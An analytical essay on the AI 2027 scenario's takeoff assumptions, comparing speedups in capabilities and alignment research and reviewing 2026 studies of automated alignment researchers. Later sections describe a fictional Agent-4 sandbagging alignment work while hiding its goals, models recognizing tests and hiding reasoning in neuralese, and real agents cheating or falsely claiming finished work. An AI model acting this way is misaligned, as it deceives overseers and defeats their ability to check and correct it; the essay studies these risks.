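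Newman agreed that his real disagreement was about an earlier stage, where he thought either the superhuman coder would speed up research less or AI would take much longer to learn the rest of the job. He argued that building better models involves far more than the typical work of someone with a machine learning doctorate, including collecting data and maintaining large computer systems. If AI needed 20 human-only years to learn all this instead of 4, the stage after the superhuman coder would last two years instead of five months. Because the multiplier is still small at that stage, each extra human-only year adds more calendar time there than at any later stage. The commenter thought the scenario's multipliers were too high but its human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

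Work outside the lab is harder to speed up. Second Thoughts describes a San Francisco parking lot that the self-driving car company Waymo rented next to two apartment buildings. When many idle cars gathered there at night, they honked at one another, a problem nobody had noticed until the cars were on real streets. OpenBrain has to teach its models every intellectual skill in simulation, with almost no time to discover problems like this. This matters less for an AI that only needs to be good at AI research, because a company can test most of those results on its own computers.

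Amdahl's law also implies that the more of the process companies have automated, the more they gain from removing people from what remains. If the automated work takes almost no time, going from 50% to 60% automation raises the speedup from 2 to 2.5, but going from 80% to 90% raises it from 5 to 10. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, argues that this gives companies a growing incentive to automate the steps that people still do. It cites Anthropic's figure that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input.

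### Experiments and compute

An AI that could do every part of a researcher's job would still need chips to test its ideas. If it worked 30 times as fast as a person with the same chips, it would have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of its own work. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, since researchers at leading AI companies use more compute, and then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. At 22% of its full speed, the AI would do research about 7 times as fast as a person. The formula in their footnote gives 26%, which would make the result nearly 8, but this error is small compared with the uncertainty in a poll of six people.

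They then multiplied by 3 because there are also 30 times as many AI researchers, and by 2.5 because every copy is as good as the best human. They roughly halved the total for lack of diversity, which left 26. A survey of five current and former AI company employees gave 24 after adjustment, and they settled on 25. A mistake in the factor of 2.5 would affect both calculations, and that factor comes from eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

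They estimated the superhuman coder's speedup of 5 by multiplying guesses for each separate benefit. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they rejected as too high. They acknowledge that this is a reason to suspect 5 is too high as well. When the employees in the survey estimated each benefit separately, the product averaged 14, almost three times their direct answer. People seem to overestimate the total when they multiply gains that partly depend on the same chips.

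Whether AI research can keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips also depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Researchers describe this with a number r, which is how many times the value of AI's research labor doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. If AI does all the research and its labor sets the pace, each doubling of total research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore slows if r is below 1, and if r is above 1 it accelerates until it meets some other limit. With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and with r = 0.8, each takes 15% longer.

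Tom Davidson, who later published on the subject with the research group Forethought, estimated r at 2 in 2022. By April 2025 he had lowered this to 1.2, at which each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate a value of about 4 from their own guesses. They also report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in work published by the research institute Epoch AI, think r is probably near or below 1 when the compute and data that experiments need are counted. On that view, software improvements alone would increase AI's efficiency less than tenfold before the acceleration ended.

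Davidson estimates r at 1.2 and Kokotajlo and Lifland at 4, mostly because they measure progress differently. Davidson starts with efficiency, meaning how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old model. Kokotajlo and Lifland also want to count how much more compute old algorithms would need to match a new model, which could be far more. In their example, Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and never play as well as the best chess engines. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for such gains, but they think the correction should be larger. Their point is reasonable, but they admit that these gains are harder to measure, so their 4 is mostly intuition. Even Davidson's lower figure is above 1, and he gave a 50% chance that full automation would fit three years of normal AI progress into one.

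In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect at least some speedup. They say limited compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could reduce it, and they find little direct evidence for a self-reinforcing loop.

### Research taste

Since chips limit the number of experiments, a company can go much faster only by learning more from each one. The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 rely on such gains. In the same survey of eight friends, the median respondent thought a company staffed only with its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed only with median researchers. Better choice of experiments accounted for 3.25 of that. The gap between a superintelligent AI researcher and the best human is twice the gap between the best human and the median one, and 3.25 squared is about 10,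 so Kokotajlo and Lifland raised the multiplier from 25 to 250.

This assumes that improvements in taste keep yielding the same gains beyond the range anyone has observed. Their main argument, which they call highly speculative, is that the best researchers don't seem to be close to a limit, and that it would be a coincidence if the limit lay just above the best person measured so far. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Choosing between two given ideas is easier than finding a good one among thousands, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that AI can acquire taste than that its taste can far exceed ours.

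The project's later model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, makes research taste the main driver of the takeoff. After the automated coder arrives, the time to a superhuman AI researcher depends on how much automated coding helps, how good the AI's taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. Further gains in coding help less and less because compute for experiments runs short.

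The fastest takeoffs in the model usually need what the team calls a taste-only singularity. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, which leads to AI with still better taste. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the last, even with no extra chips and no better coding. Otherwise the takeoff slows down, and reaching superintelligence requires more compute. The simulations include takeoffs of a few months as well as ones that stall.

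With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and it doesn't account for companies switching to research that needs less compute. The nine months in *AI 2027* are at the fast end of what Lifland, one of its authors, now expects. Kokotajlo considers the new model the best available but trusts it less on takeoff speed than on dates, because few people have studied takeoff speed.

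### What the 2026 measurements show

In 2026 researchers began to compare the multiplier with evidence from real companies, much of it supplied by the companies themselves. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey about model use to discuss the danger from automated research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that this evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because of its size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and earlier METR research showing that people judge such things poorly. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which is the situation the story's multipliers of 3 and 4 describe. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated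 R&D" section* adds that the case relies substantially on unpublished evidence, only some of which Anthropic had shared with the reviewers.

Companies also publish figures on how much work AI does. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each human workday in November 2026. This doesn't mean that research went 5.7 times as fast, because agents may be doing work that nobody would have paid a person to do, and the slower human steps still limit the overall pace.

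Thomas Kwa, who built the simpler timelines model, examined what can be inferred about Anthropic's researchers from the company's growing code output. He starts by assuming that every project needs a fixed amount of work other than coding. If that work took half the time before AI, even instant coding could at most double code output. A larger increase would mean that the fixed-work assumption is wrong, or that people now write code they once would have skipped. One reader suggested the latter, since a team can now test more product ideas and still find good ones about as often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modeling assumptions and conclusion.

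METR's independent assessment of Anthropic from November 2026 found that the company's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. This is closer to the story's multiplier for algorithmic progress, but it measures overall progress on well-specified tasks. The story's rule about compute gives a rough way to convert it to that multiplier.

The AI Futures Project credited AI with 80% of the acceleration, or progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Solving 0.5 × m + 0.5 = 1.7 gives an average multiplier m of 2.4 over the year to October 2026. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 2 by January 2027 with the latest version of Agent-1, so this conversion also puts Anthropic ahead of the story. With the same 80% share, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to multipliers from about 1.5, similar to OpenBrain's assistants of early 2026, to about 4.2, similar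 to its superhuman coder.

The conversion could be wrong in either direction. Compute may no longer account for half of progress, and AI improves fastest at well-specified tasks, so the true multiplier could be lower. It could also be higher, because Anthropic's researchers already had some AI help during the earlier period, while the imaginary twin has none.

In a November filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it may soon meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Pistillo and colleagues cite the filing as one sign of how far automation has gone. The filing is Anthropic's own account of itself, written for investors, who have reason to welcome faster progress.

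Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks focus on software engineering and measure much less of the work of generating and prioritizing ideas, which the later multipliers depend on. To get better evidence, they recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time and run randomized trials comparing people's work with and without AI. Staff surveys are easier to run, but they have the weaknesses that METR found in Anthropic's survey.

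## Why alignment research gains less speed than capabilities research

The plot of *AI 2027* depends on the assumption that AI speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research, but the scenario never puts a number on the difference. Every multiplier in the story, from 1.5 in early 2026 to 50 in September 2027, measures algorithmic progress. *AI 2027* says only that Agent-3 can greatly speed up alignment research, especially the coding. The closest it comes to a comparison is a footnote explaining that Agent-3 is worse at alignment research than at capabilities research, because OpenBrain trained it heavily on capabilities research and hardly at all on alignment research, which is also inherently harder to train for.

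### The relative speedup

How much a lag matters depends on how much work remains on each side. Suppose that alignment needs A years of work at the pace of human researchers, and that a dangerous capability needs C years. If AI makes alignment research a times as fast and capabilities research c times as fast, alignment is ready after A/a years and the capability arrives after C/c years. Alignment is ready in time only if A/a ≤ C/c, which is the same as

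a/c ≥ A/C.

The left side is the relative speedup, which is the speedup of alignment research divided by that of capabilities research. The table uses an invented example in which A is 5 and C is 3, so the relative speedup has to be at least 1.67. The last column gives the capability progress the company makes before alignment is ready, in years of work at the human pace.

| Speedup of capabilities research | Speedup of alignment research | Capability arrives after | Alignment is ready after | Gap | Capability progress during the gap |
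|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36 months | 60 months | 24 months | 2 years |
| 10 times | 10 times | 3.6 months | 6 months | 2.4 months | 2 years |
| 10 times | 4 times | 3.6 months | 15 months | 11.4 months | 9.5 years |
| 10 times | 17 times | 3.6 months | 3.5 months | None | None |

If AI makes both kinds of research 10 times as fast, the gap between the dangerous capability and the alignment work it requires shrinks from 24 months to 2.4, but the capability still comes first. If alignment research goes only 4 times as fast, the gap is 11.4 months. That is less than half the gap without AI, but it is more dangerous because capabilities research goes 10 times as fast throughout. During the gap, the company makes as much progress past the danger point as it would have made in 9.5 years without AI, instead of 2.

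A smaller speedup for alignment research can also put a capability ahead of the alignment work it requires when that work would otherwise have finished first. If human researchers needed two years for the alignment work and three for the capability, they would finish alignment a year early. If AI made alignment research 4 times faster and capabilities research 10 times faster, the alignment work would take 6 months and the capability would arrive after 3.6 months.

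A company can make up the difference by pausing capabilities research while alignment research continues. In the example, the pause would have to last 2.4 months if both kinds of research sped up tenfold, and 11.4 months if alignment research sped up only fourfold. When the warning signs about Agent-4 appear, OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent. A long pause could not be made believable in the scenario, so its slowdown ending needs alignment to be fairly easy or alignment research to go very fast.

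Nobody knows A or C, and the speedups don't stay constant. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 4 to 50 in six months, so the relative speedup matters most late in the takeoff. The example also leaves out compute, which grows steadily, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress only 5.5 times as fast. If the dangerous capability depends as much on compute as on better methods, it arrives after 6.5 months instead of 3.6, and alignment research has to go about 9 times as fast instead of 17 times.

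### Where the lag comes from in the story

OpenBrain can train Agent-3 to be honest only about things that someone can check. Agent-3 sometimes uses statistical tricks to make weak results look exciting, and before its honesty training it sometimes invents data. Training makes both rarer. Researchers can tell honest answers from dishonest ones on well-defined machine learning tasks, and Agent-3 passes their tests, but it tells people what they want to hear on questions that nobody can check. Alignment researchers need a reliable answer about whether current methods will work on a superintelligence. When OpenBrain's staff ask Agent-3 about the AI race, it mentions serious theoretical concerns about this, then adds that the methods seem to be working well so far.

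Capabilities training also depends on checking work. OpenBrain lets a model spend extra time on a task, keeps the best attempts, and trains the next version to produce work of that quality directly. This first worked in math and coding, where the right answer is clear. By 2027 in the story, AI systems can also judge less clear-cut work, such as the quality of a report. This is a problem for the scenario, because AI systems that can judge research well enough to train better researchers might also be able to judge alignment research. The story's most likely answer is that Agent-3 has learned to aim for what looks good to OpenBrain, so it is a poor judge of whether something only looks good.

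People also need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. Suppose Agent-3 does ten days of human work in a day, checking it takes three days, and the next step has to wait for the check. Ten days of work then take four, a speedup of 2.5. Even if Agent-3 worked instantly, the speedup would be only 3.3. Capabilities researchers can often skip the check because they can see from a test score whether a change worked. Agent-2 helps with the checking, but it is less capable than the model it checks.

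OpenBrain could check more work at once by assigning more people, but its leaders have other priorities. Of the 200 employees who know what Agent-2 can do, 140 work on capabilities and 10 on alignment. The company patches the bad behavior it notices without knowing whether the patches fix the cause. Its general attitude is that current methods seem to work, so anyone who disagrees has to prove it. Agent-3's training has given it the same optimism. It fails to align Agent-4 for much the same reasons as the human staff, who can't tell success from failure and whose leaders won't give up capability or performance for safety.

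A company could change its staffing and priorities within weeks, but it can't create a reliable test of honesty just by deciding to. The scenario's argument that alignment research would lag is therefore strongest on the difficulty of checking alignment.

### Why alignment is hard to measure

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute examine the problem of checking in much more detail. Kokotajlo is among the reviewers they thank. They argue that automated research could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AIs doing the research are not sabotaging it or scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.

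In one scenario, a company uses each generation of AI, along with human researchers, to align the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. A single overconfident estimate can therefore lead the company to use a misaligned model to work on all the later ones.

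Bowkis and colleagues separate crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, while experts may reasonably disagree on fuzzy ones. People easily do some fuzzy tasks, such as judging whether a picture shows a bus. On others, human judgment is systematically wrong, so neither human review nor training on human feedback will correct the mistakes.

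Capabilities researchers meet fewer fuzzy tasks because they can usually measure what they want. They train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers cannot safely test directly whether a powerful model would misbehave, because they would have to put it in situations where it could do serious harm. They use proxies instead, such as honesty tests, probes of the model's internal signals, and experiments on weaker models. Then they have to judge how much the proxies reveal about the powerful model.

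Combining the evidence is also hard when the pieces share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next model isn't scheming. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the odds of scheming start even and each paper halves them, ten independent papers lower the odds to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher, even though no single paper contains a mistake in its reasoning.

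Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to catch, for several reasons:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, one might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
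- Copies of the same AI share training and blind spots, so they are likely to be wrong in the same way.
- AI systems produce much more research, which makes hidden connections between results harder to spot and puts reviewers under pressure to work quickly.
- A solution for superintelligence may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

Bowkis and colleagues have more limited evidence from current models. They cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These tests show that AI systems misreport their work when a task is too hard, but not that reviewers would miss it. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

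In most sciences, later work corrects earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, but they gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. A company that wrongly trusts a superintelligence may not get a chance to correct itself, so Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI researchers must do the hardest judgment tasks well the first time.

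Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train AI for alignment work that is too hard for people to judge unaided. The first is to train it on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. For instance, a company might train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then have it design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI may learn little about honesty from them. The second is scalable oversight, which helps people judge the harder work, for example by breaking a question into smaller ones or having AI systems debate it. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgment, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are related.

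They show how a company could fail without any sabotage, but do not estimate how likely this is. Their argument also means that research output is a poor measure of progress when estimating the relative speedup. An AI that writes alignment papers 10 times as fast has not raised a, the speedup of alignment research, to 10 if the papers share a serious mistake that nobody has found.

### What automated alignment researchers have done

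Some alignment problems are easier to measure, and researchers at Anthropic have made progress in automating work on them. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that reduces safety failures in language models with little human help, including political bias and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examines whether AI models can speed up alignment researchers as much as they help to build their own successors. Anthropic gave AI agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. It reports that the agents outperformed human researchers and that automating this kind of research already seems practical.

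In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of failure. These include deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

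Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the other copies to build on. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(trained score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

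The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so it dropped to zero if any one failed to improve. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered the small model's scores in math, general knowledge or following instructions. The copies were not allowed to train on benchmark data or on answers from a stronger model, and another copy of Claude read their code to enforce this.

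According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up in Petri, an auditing tool that simulates long conversations designed to bring out bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents worked toward only one benchmark, the result did not generalize, so much of the success depended on people having already built several different tests for each failure.

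### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

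The setup favored the agents. The human researchers could not test an idea and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so probably benefited from luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on the model's other abilities. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison either. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

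In another test, 30 runs started from a human researcher's idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. For problems like these, human research taste seems to add little once someone has decided what to measure. This is stronger evidence about finding methods than about choosing problems, because people had already chosen all ten failures and their benchmarks.

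Anthropic also tried something closer to OpenBrain's plan of using one model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while OpenBrain has to manage much larger differences. The early version had also already received some training on alignment data.

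Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported method. The agents tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, which made the cheating easier to catch. Chen and colleagues warn that an AI more determined to get a high score could tamper with the scoring or hide what it was doing.

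### How far the result reaches

The experiment was first published on Anthropic's alignment blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Chen and colleagues, citing Bowkis and colleagues, say that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive when a company later trains the model heavily for other tasks, the kind of training that wears away Agent-3's good behavior in the story. Some failures have no benchmark because they are too new or too rare.

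The more alignment research resembles the experiment, the more the result should change estimates of the relative speedup. In the earlier example, alignment needed five years of human work. Suppose half of this work is measurable and goes 10 times as fast, while the other half goes twice as fast. The measurable half then takes 3 months and the rest takes 15, for a total of 18 months and an overall speedup of 3.3. Better versions of the automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built could save at most the 3 months spent on the measurable half. If 90% of the work were measurable, the total would fall to 8.4 months, still too late for a capability that arrives after 3.6 months.

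These agents may therefore help alignment most by making more of it measurable. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, and a model that would predict which failures the next generation of models is likely to have. Bowkis and colleagues see a danger in going further and letting AI systems design the measures, because a flaw in one measure would spread to all the research that relies on it.

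### Whether alignment research needs fewer chips

Limited compute slows automated capabilities research and might slow alignment research less. Alignment researchers who mostly read transcripts, design tests or work on theory would spend less time waiting for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that limited compute cuts the speedup in capabilities research from 30-fold to about 7-fold. If some alignment work needed no experiments, it could in principle go 30 times as fast. Its speedup relative to capabilities research would then be more than 4, above the 1.67 that the example requires.

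The August experiment gives this argument some support, because each attempt needed only half an hour on one chip and the agents could try hundreds of ideas. But it used small models and failures that appear quickly. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on all ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, each search ran for a week. They expect harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

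The alignment research that needs the fewest chips is often the hardest to check. Writing down a new theory of why models deceive takes almost no computing power, but a company can spend months deciding whether to believe it. Mathematical proofs are an exception because they need few chips and experts can verify them, but nobody knows how much alignment research can take that form. Research that does need chips depends on a company to provide them, and OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received far less than the share of computing power it was promised.

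### The case for optimism, and the missing measurement

Anthropic says it wants automated alignment research to help safety work keep pace as AI begins to build itself, and it calls the August results "early positive signals". Chan and colleagues argue that automating routine work could leave human researchers more time for oversight and speed up the development of tools that check AI systems automatically. They also argue that AI systems that do research leave detailed logs of their reasoning and actions, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. Each of these would shorten the checking that holds alignment research back in the story.

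They point out, however, that a company could instead use the saved time for capabilities research. They think safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehavior. In their March 2026 paper, they found it unclear whether AI had raised safety teams' productivity more or less than other teams'. METR's November estimate doesn't resolve this, because it measures how much faster Anthropic's models gained ability.

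Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start collecting the missing data. A company could compare its models' scores on safety research tasks with their scores on capabilities research tasks, though there are still too few tests of safety work such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). It could also use staff surveys and randomized trials to compare safety teams with other teams. These methods would show whether safety teams are producing research faster, but finding the relative speedup would also require knowing how much of that research is correct.

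## Handing alignment research to AI systems that may be misaligned

People check research slowly, so a company can save a lot of time by letting AI systems do the checking too, but those systems then need to be aligned already. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain hands alignment research to Agent-3 in April 2027.

### How the three-step plan plays out

OpenBrain takes its plan from OpenAI's Superalignment team: align Agent-3, verify the result, then use Agent-3 to align the next model.

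Researchers try to align Agent-3 with existing methods, such as training it to reason carefully about the Spec. The methods partly work, in that Agent-3 isn't scheming against OpenBrain, but it aims for what looks good to the company instead of what is good.

Tests of this are inconclusive. Researchers wipe Agent-3's memory and ask the same question in a different way to see whether the answers match. They also stage honeypots, but Agent-3 is smart enough to guess that some situations are staged. They train misaligned models on purpose to learn whether their methods would correct one. In the worst cases the methods fail, and the model acts aligned during training and testing but misbehaves afterward. Agent-3's good behavior therefore has three possible explanations. It may have adopted the Spec, its behavior may change when its circumstances do, or it may be waiting for a chance to misbehave.

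Passing a test is good evidence of alignment only if a misaligned model would probably have failed it. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and that an aligned model passes their tests 99% of the time. If a schemer passes 90% of the time because it recognizes the tests, a pass lowers that chance only to about 19%. If a schemer passes 10% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 2.5%. These numbers are invented, but OpenBrain's experiments with deliberately misaligned models suggest that its own tests are closer to the first case.

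OpenBrain goes ahead anyway. Most of the people who know about Agent-3 believe it has adopted the Spec, because they have no specific evidence that it hasn't. Copies of Agent-3 start work on aligning Agent-4.

### The status of each model

| Model | Alignment in the story | How it behaves | Its part in building the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | Mostly aligned | Flatters people somewhat and repeats the company's official positions | Produces training data for Agent-3 and helps people to monitor it |
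| Agent-3 | Misaligned, but not adversarial | Honest only about things that training could check | Tries to align Agent-4 to the Spec and fails |
| Agent-4 | Adversarially misaligned | Does most tasks as instructed while hiding its goals | Plans to align Agent-5 to Agent-4 |

Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, to grow in knowledge and influence, and to avoid losing power. Its individual copies don't mind when researchers shut them down, which happens constantly in ordinary work, but as a group they try to survive and expand, much as a company does. They care about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about the preferences of insects.

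Agent-4 doesn't try to escape because OpenBrain will let it design its successor if it keeps appearing aligned. In the meantime, it holds back effort on the small share of alignment research that might solve the alignment problem or expose its misalignment. OpenBrain sees indirect signs of this. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers disturb its thinking, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Tools that monitor its internal activity also flag thoughts about deception, though they sometimes give false alarms.

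### Why training produces other goals

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes the training pressures that could make Agent-3 misaligned. About 95% of the research effort and experiment compute devoted to Agent-3 goes toward improving its abilities. Automated graders score its work, and training reinforces whatever scores well. A small part of the training concerns the Spec, but because the graders can't reliably check honesty, breaking the Spec sometimes scores better than following it.

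In *AI 2027*, early alignment training succeeds in making Agent-3 see itself as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Long training on difficult tasks then weakens this identity. Agent-3 may stretch the meaning of "honest" until a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie, or decide that being helpful matters more. It also learns that gathering information and flattering people are useful for many tasks. At first it does these things to be a good assistant, but working out the reason every time takes effort, and eventually it pursues them for their own sake. Once it has learned to show researchers what they want to see, further training may not change its goals much. *AI 2027* compares it to a teenager who nods through a parent's lecture.

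Kokotajlo gives an example of how training can distort a rule without removing it. If the Spec tells Agent-3 to act in the best interests of humanity, Agent-3 might think hard about this, conclude that humanity would be better off with slower AI progress, and complain. Researchers who noticed would probably treat the complaint as a bug and keep training. Thinking about the question would also leave Agent-3 less time for its task. Training therefore favors a model that considers the company's plans good for humanity.

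A model can also learn the wrong goal even when every grader is accurate. Kokotajlo describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it toward that corner. Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner had earned the same reward in training, so the network could not learn from the reward which goal the researchers intended.

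Kokotajlo sorts the possible goals into six groups. He, Larsen and Lifland each estimated how likely each group is to feature prominently in an AI at Agent-3's level. An AI can have several kinds of goal at once, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Spec says | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intend, even where the Spec differs | 15% | 30% | 40% |
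| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting rewarded, or doing whatever would earn reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, such as knowledge or power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else, such as ideas absorbed from science fiction | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland disagree widely about what goals the AI would have. Kokotajlo gives a probability ten times Larsen's that it would seek reward, and Lifland gives a probability eight times Larsen's that it would follow the Spec. But all three think it at least 80% likely that the AI would follow different goals in different situations. For example, it might obey the Spec where the rules are explicit and otherwise do whatever scores best.

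Kokotajlo also gives reasons to doubt that training will produce an AI obsessed with reward. The graders may be accurate enough that conflicts between reward and the Spec rarely come up. Most people aren't obsessed with whatever reinforces their behavior. A careful company could test for this goal by offering the model a real reward for plainly breaking the Spec.

AI 2027 gives Agent-3 a distorted version of the Spec and Agent-4 goals that had correlated with reward. Kokotajlo's arguments support Agent-3's kind of misalignment better than Agent-4's, because they explain how an AI could come to cut corners and flatter its overseers, as some people and companies do. Agent-4 must also recognize that its goals conflict with OpenBrain's and coordinate its copies to act on that conflict, and the estimates in the table don't cover those steps.

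### Whether people can read the reasoning

People could notice such a change much sooner if they could read what the model was thinking. Current AI models write out intermediate steps in words before they answer. In the story, OpenBrain replaces this with "neuralese", in which the model passes its internal state directly to its next step of thinking. A model that chooses each word from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on at most 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000) per word, about the size of one number in its internal state. That state contains thousands of numbers, so neuralese could carry more than 1,000 times as much information. People can't read neuralese, so they have to ask Agent-3 to translate its own thoughts, and later Agent-3 can't read Agent-4's.

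*AI 2027* concedes that if the AI systems that first automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". In April 2025 the team knew of no leading company that used neuralese in its best models, probably because it makes training less efficient. A company can train an ordinary model on all the words of a sentence at once, but with neuralese each step has to wait for the one before. The team expected this tradeoff to look much better by April 2027. It said readable reasoning could also be lost if models learned an efficient artificial language, or if companies trained the English to look nice until models learned to hide messages in it.

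The 2026 evidence is mixed. Anthropic's automated researchers tended to reveal their cheating in their written reasoning, so at least one very capable model was still writing reasoning that people could read and use in August. But Pistillo and colleagues report that models are getting better at hiding misalignment and at recognizing tests. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish companies' released models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". Readable reasoning helps only if it includes the relevant thoughts, and catching some models that cheat doesn't show how many others kept their plans out of the text.

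### How errors compound

Suppose a company hands its research from one generation of AI to the next five times, and each handover has a 90% chance of preserving alignment. If the handovers are independent and the company can never repair a failure, the chance that the last generation is still aligned is 0.9⁵, or 59%. After ten handovers, it is 35%. For a 95% chance after five handovers, each one needs a 99% chance of preserving alignment.

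However, the handovers in the story are not independent, because Agent-3 fails to align Agent-4 for much the same reasons that people failed to align Agent-3. A shared cause can raise the chance that all five handovers succeed above 59%. In an extreme case, there is a 90% chance that the company's methods always work and a 10% chance that they never do. Each handover still has a 90% chance of success, but all five succeed 90% of the time. If the methods fail, though, repeating them doesn't help.

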